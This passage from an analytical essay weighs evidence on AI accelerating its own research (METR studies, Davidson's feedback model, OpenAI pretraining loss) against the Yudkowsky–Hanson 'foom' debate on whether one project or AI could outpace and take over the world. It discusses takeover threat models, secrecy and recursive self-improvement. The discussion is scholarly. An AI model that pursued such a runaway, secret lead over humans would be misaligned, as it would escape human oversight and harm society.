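Programming is a natural place to look because Engelbart chose programmers as his first users partly so that their gains would feed back into the research. The best-controlled evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers simulated a coin flip for each one to decide whether AI was allowed. When it was, most developers used a code editor with one of Anthropic's Claude models.

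The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

The developers misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points. This casts doubt on Engelbart's view that his group could begin without elaborate measurement because any gain would be obvious. It also supports Yudkowsky's warning against judging a tool by how much it seems to help. But the study can't give a value for k, because the researchers timed separate tasks and didn't track whether the finished work made later work faster.

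The models in that trial are also long out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had taken part before, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the new recruits, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on time.

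METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

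Output inside AI companies has grown much more. In July, METR (2026) cited a report from Anthropic that its Mythos model had led its staff to merge eight times as much code. Staff estimated that their own productivity had risen about fourfold, and METR advised great caution even about that estimate. METR also noted that it is hard to infer research progress from the amount of code written. This is Yudkowsky's distinction between visible and reinvestable improvement, and only reinvestable improvement counts toward k. If eight times as much code makes research only slightly faster, the extra code does little to help the company build better AI.

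### AI and AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring what matters. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI assistance.

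If that is right, AI already helps its own development in a way that nobody has shown Engelbart's tools helped theirs. That favors the weaker claim, since a tool that does part of the thinking seems to behave differently from a mouse. But the estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at the 80 percent.

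The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still growing in late 2026, pointing out that OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, around the time the company began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best models' scores began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. AI agents were not yet good enough at programming to have caused this. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so it may have come from the same change in training methods, adopted later. If so, it was mostly a one-time boost from a human discovery.

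In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, examines what the assessment implies for a lasting feedback loop. He breaks the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He asks whether the loop is strong enough to speed up over time if the amount of computing power stays fixed.

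A simple model shows how the three steps combine. Suppose that doubling the quality of AI software multiplies research labor by 2^a, doubling labor multiplies total research effort by 2^b, and doubling all the research done so far multiplies software quality by 2^c. If X is the research done so far, then apart from a constant,

dX/dt = X^k, where k = abc.

This k has a threshold at 1, like the k in the nuclear pile, but below 1 the growth slows down instead of stopping. Each doubling of X takes 19 percent longer than the one before if k is 0.75, and 16 percent less time if k is 1.25. With a = 1 and c = 1.5, k is 1.5 when extra labor is as good as extra effort of every kind (b = 1), but only 0.75 when a shortage of computing for experiments lowers b to 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that an AI could do all the thinking in AI research and k could still be above or below 1.

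Davidson describes how far the assessment changed his mind about each of the three steps, but gives no figures. He now thinks the first is much stronger than he did before, because research labor grew greatly while the models improved by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. He changed his mind only slightly about the second. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in computing, which counts against the view that extra labor is useless without more computing, but computing could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He thinks the third step is a little stronger too, because part of the speedup seems to have come from progress getting easier. Overall, he now thinks an accelerating loop is more likely, but writes that "it could still go either way".

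OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This measures how badly a model predicts text before the training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

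That ratio exaggerates how much AI progress as a whole has sped up. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. The old rate was therefore unusually slow. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement.

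The cause of the break is also uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with computing power to spare. He calls this the "null hypothesis to beat". The loss figures don't show whether this or a loop in which AI speeds up AI research caused the break, because they measure only how good the models were, not how much work went into them or who did it.

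Even a speedup that AI did cause could be a single boost, like the compiler's. A k above 1 would mean each gain brings the next one sooner, with computing power and staff held fixed. The curves don't show this so far. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress was roughly linear both before and after each company's speedup, which looks more like one step up in pace than continuing acceleration. But there is less than a year and a half of data since Anthropic's speedup, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent another speedup.

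## Dependence on the outside world

In the second half of "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky gives his other reason for putting Engelbart's k below 1, which is that the team produced very little of the progress it used. This would apply even if the team's tools had helped with the hidden part of inventing.

Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if Engelbart had followed UberTool's plan, keeping his technology to himself and selling only services. He expects Engelbart would not have gotten far ahead of everyone else. Better computers came from thousands or millions of engineers, nearly all of them outside Engelbart's laboratory, and he had no machine that could do their work.

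### A team that makes 1 percent of its progress

Suppose a team uses 100 units of progress a year and makes one of them itself. If better tools raise its own output by 50 percent, it has 100.5 units, a gain of half a percent. Yudkowsky compares this to a uranium pile in which only 1 percent of the uranium is available for the chain reaction.

To double the total progress it uses, the team would have to make 101 units a year instead of one. A team that made half of the progress it used would only have to triple its output. In general, a team that makes a share s of the progress it uses must multiply its output by 1 + 1/s to double that total.

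Keeping its work secret doesn't help the team much. Suppose the team's rivals get the same 99 units from the rest of the world but none of the team's own work. The improved team then advances 100.5 units a year and its rivals advance 99. After ten years the team is 15 units ahead, a distance its rivals cover in about eight weeks. Yudkowsky says a company with trade secrets is in this position, with one small advantage on top of the progress everyone gets.

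These sums assume that a unit made inside the team can replace a unit from outside. Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate for the 2013 book, suggests a less favorable comparison, Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a program run on several processors. If a fraction f of a job becomes n times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. When f is 1 percent, even an infinite speedup of that part makes the whole job only about 1 percent faster. Engelbart's case probably lay between the two, since good software can partly make up for a slow computer.

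Yudkowsky doesn't say how he arrived at 1 percent, and the right figure depends on what one counts. Engelbart's laboratory bought its computers, so it produced almost none of the hardware progress it relied on. But few other groups were building systems for writing and linking documents on a screen, so it must have produced far more than 1 percent of the progress in that area. The example fits Engelbart only if hardware and general computer science limited him more than his own software did. That seems likely, though Yudkowsky doesn't argue for it.

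### A thousand times as many brains

Yudkowsky also imagines a team whose tools make it 50 percent more productive. That gain leads to another of 10 percent, which leads to one of 1 percent, making the team about 1.67 times as productive as before. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains, the team is still hopelessly behind. The ratio of each gain to the one before it, k, also falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

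This example conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that adding researchers yields less than proportional progress. In the same series he argues that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, and in 2011 he said that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers but not the progress. If so, an outside world with a thousand times as many brains has much less than a thousand times the output. The team would still lose, but the example overstates its disadvantage.

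Yudkowsky's exception for a tool that is itself a mind applies here too, because the team would then not have to wait for outside engineers. Without such a tool, he says, a company can only choose between giving its own people a 10 percent boost and selling it to everybody.

### Warren Buffett and the mouse

Yudkowsky argues that a team with a small but lasting advantage doesn't necessarily attract enough money to become large. His example is the investor Warren Buffett, whose company, Berkshire Hathaway, had long earned higher returns than the economy as a whole. Once its record was long enough to rule out luck, investors could have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it, but the company grew mostly by reinvesting its own gains. Yudkowsky blames, among other things, financial advisers who didn't want to seem irrelevant and Buffett's own odd preferences.

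He thinks a half-percent advantage in research would attract even less notice. People care more about money than about scientific progress, yet they ignore much larger differences in interest rates. Companies and universities routinely hinder their scientists in ways that reduce what they could achieve by more than 10 percent. Inventors also capture little of the value they create.

The Buffett example also shows how slowly an advantage compounds at a steady rate. A company that starts at a millionth of the size of the economy and grows 10 percent a year relative to it needs about 145 years to catch up. A team that wants to dominate within a few years needs a far larger advantage than Buffett's, or one that keeps increasing.

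Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart succeeded at much of what he set out to do, since computer mice "did take over the world". But the benefits spread slowly and became part of ordinary economic growth. He concludes that for a single project to foom, it must "swallow as much as possible" of the processes that drive its growth. It can't improve the processes it leaves outside, which lowers its k.

### Was computing itself the UberTool?

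Some of the post's first readers thought Engelbart's plan had worked, though not for Engelbart himself. One commenter said that the ultimate UberTool was the whole of computing since 1970, including the internet and Google, and that humanity as a whole might already have gone critical. Another wrote that "the 'foom' is now."

Yudkowsky agreed that humanity is in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere. But he reserved the word for growth that is fast to the observer, because he was asking whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could foom relative to human society. A commenter objected that, by this definition, participants in the growth would never reach a foom, because it would keep moving away from them like a rainbow. Someone else answered that this was no comfort, because humans would not be participants.

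Yudkowsky's answer fits Hanson's question, which was about a small team. But the commenters' example also supports Hanson, because the tools they describe improved one another for decades and the gains went to everyone who used computers rather than to one project.

### If Engelbart had made his own chips

The book includes no comment by Hanson under the Engelbart post. Yudkowsky continued the discussion the next day in "Total Nano Domination", where he notes that no person, group or country ever turned an early lead in computing into control of the world. He then asks whether molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things atom by atom, would be different.

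Engelbart needed others to make his chips and generate his electricity. If he had kept his software secret, he couldn't have used it to improve the chips or the electricity supply. A nanotechnology group might build its own solar cells and use its factories to make more factories. More of the benefit from each improvement would then go toward making the next one.

Yudkowsky adds that Engelbart would have failed even with his own chips and power supply, because using computers to make computers doesn't give a strong enough advantage to keep k above 1. A team that does everything itself can still have tools that help too little with the next invention. His two reasons for Engelbart's failure are therefore separate, and a project must overcome both to foom.

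He doesn't think nanotechnology would necessarily produce a single winner either. A machine might make 50, 90 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from a supplier, so several countries could approach full self-replication together. Even after they achieved it, someone would have to design and debug the things the machines would build.

Yudkowsky is more worried about researchers becoming software. He imagines a state that is the first to have uploads (software copies of human brains) capable of research, running 10,000 times as fast as people. Every hour gives them about a year to work, which they use to make themselves faster, so a rival only one day behind might never catch up. He says he doesn't believe this particular story, but he uses it to argue that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own manufacturing and research.

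Hanson welcomed the post as the heart of Yudkowsky's argument, "at long last". Two days later, in another comment thread, Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

1. Progress is smooth enough that nobody takes everything, even if competitors keep secrets.
2. Progress is steep enough for one competitor to dominate if they keep secrets, but not if they share.
3. Progress has sudden jumps or is hard to share, so one competitor may be able to take over despite efforts to share.

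He placed nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third.

### Hanson's case that AI would be dependent too

Hanson replied to the nanotechnology post the same day with "Dreams of Autarky", a set of selections from an essay he wrote in 1999. He argues that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient units, such as space colonies that supply all their own materials, because people evolved in small tribes that were self-sufficient. People could build independent colonies in Antarctica more easily than in space, but few want to. He says small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are groups that trade, which remain far ahead.

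Hanson thinks the idea of one small group suddenly outgrowing the world rests on the same mistake. It requires a technology whose progress depends only on its own advances, and a few researchers must be able to keep producing those advances. He sees no such technology today, because advances in each place depend on advances everywhere else.

Yudkowsky answered that automation brings only a small benefit while people still do some of the steps, and a much larger one once they do none. He also pointed out that a typical computer does its own hard calculations, even though sending them to a distant specialized machine would cost very little. Hanson replied that automation needn't make production local, since automated groups could specialize and trade with one another. The computing example now supports Hanson's side, because people send much of their heaviest computing, including most of their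 work with large AI models, to distant data centers.

Hanson turned to AI on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins", where he mentioned Engelbart again. He says that new technologies begin in a wide variety of designs, and he lists Engelbart's computer tools alongside steam cars and mail sent by pneumatic tube. He adds that the industry later settles on standards, and that those who stay with unusual designs usually end up on the margins.

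Yudkowsky had argued that different AIs would struggle to share what they learned. Two AIs may store their concepts of an apple so differently that neither can use the other's, and it would usually be easier for each to learn about apples itself. Hanson thought this described academic prototypes, and that commercial developers would have strong reasons to make their systems compatible. He also thought an AI would need so much knowledge that one starting from scratch on its own would rarely beat a group that shared.

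The next day, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson called locality "the real sticking point". He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small features that developers can add separately. He argued that if AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, an industry could grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead. A runaway project would need a long series of powerful insights into architecture, each making the AI good enough to find the next.

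Hanson supposes there are 20 such insights, each of which doubles the AI's effectiveness. Together they multiply it by about a million, which he says, without explaining why, would be "nowhere near enough". If the project started out as capable as a human team, that gain would let it easily outperform a world with a thousand times as many brains. He must be assuming that it starts much lower, which fits his description of an AI that grows from weak and unnoticed to dominant in a few weeks. He asks what evidence there is for so many powerful insights, and says he has seen only variations on a few old architectures.

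Yudkowsky didn't supply that evidence in his reply. He said instead that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave one another behind than that they won't leave humans behind. If he is right, AIs could leave humans behind even if no single AI gets far ahead of the others, so the danger depends less on locality than the debate does. But Hanson's original question was about a single small team, and locality remains essential to that question.

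### Later judgments of the debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson soon stopped discussing Engelbart, and neither mentioned him when they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. In that debate, Hanson's example of a lone inventor was Captain Nemo, the submarine builder in Jules Verne's novel, who develops a range of technologies on an island with a few helpers. Using a fictional character makes the idea sound silly. Engelbart was better evidence because he actually tried part of the plan.

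Much of that debate was about secrecy. Hanson said companies that move to Silicon Valley accept losing ideas to competitors when employees leave, because they gain ideas the same way. A team with 30 insights that its rivals lack may have only a small overall lead if the rivals have 30 insights of their own. Yudkowsky replied that organizations can keep secrets if they are willing to accept the burdens of secrecy, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. He said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish.

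Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that, other things being equal, a faster jump in one AI's ability would make a local takeover more likely. Before the debate, 45 audience members favored Yudkowsky's side and 40 favored Hanson's. Afterward, 32 favored Yudkowsky's and 33 Hanson's, and many more were undecided. Hanson said his win probably showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. His further summaries of the dispute in 2011 and 2013 don't mention Engelbart.

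Summaries of the original post didn't always include both of its arguments. When the forum LessWrong revisited the post in 2012, the three-sentence summary in *Seq Rerun Engelbart Insufficiently Recursive* included the argument that the mouse raised productivity but did not greatly raise people's ability to produce further increases. It omitted the argument that Engelbart also depended on the outside world.

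Sotala includes both arguments and adds his own example. If a tool accounts for 5 percent of a group's performance, improving the tool by 50 percent improves the group by 2.5 percent. If the tool accounts for half of the group's performance, the group improves by 25 percent and is much more likely to find another improvement.

Writing on the economics site Econlib in 2013, the economist Bryan Caplan sided conditionally with Hanson in the wider debate. He thought that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. A later Econlib post answering a list of claims about the dangers of AI also says that Hanson "wins" the foom debate. These verdicts show that Hanson's view appealed to people who think about growth as economists do, but neither adds evidence about how much of its own progress an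 AI project would make.

### Leads and leaks in the AI industry

The AI industry now provides some of that evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone can download. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had first released in preview four months earlier. Hanson would expect such a short lead in an industry where ideas spread easily.

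One way they spread is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI lost part of its lead by selling access to its product.

Distillation counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that sharing knowledge between AIs is difficult. Two models may represent an apple differently internally, but one can still be trained on the text that the other writes about apples. Developers can do this without a shared architecture, or even the consent of the company that made the other model.

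But rivals can't easily get the stronger model's outputs, which they need, if its owner never releases it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For most of that time, its rivals could neither use the model nor train on its outputs. Comparisons between public models can therefore make a company's lead look shorter than it is. A company that kept its best models for its own research would resemble UberTool even more.

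The value of a lead also depends on the pace of research. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, a three-month lead now represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic depends on what share of its progress a leading laboratory makes for itself, and none of this measures that share. It is surely more than 1 percent for a company with a large research staff and its own models to help them. If it were a third, a 50 percent gain in the laboratory's output would raise its total progress by about 17 percent, and quadrupling its output would double the total. But these companies still rely on outside suppliers for chips and electricity, as Engelbart did. Unless better software can make up for a shortage of both, those suppliers will limit how far the laboratory can get ahead.
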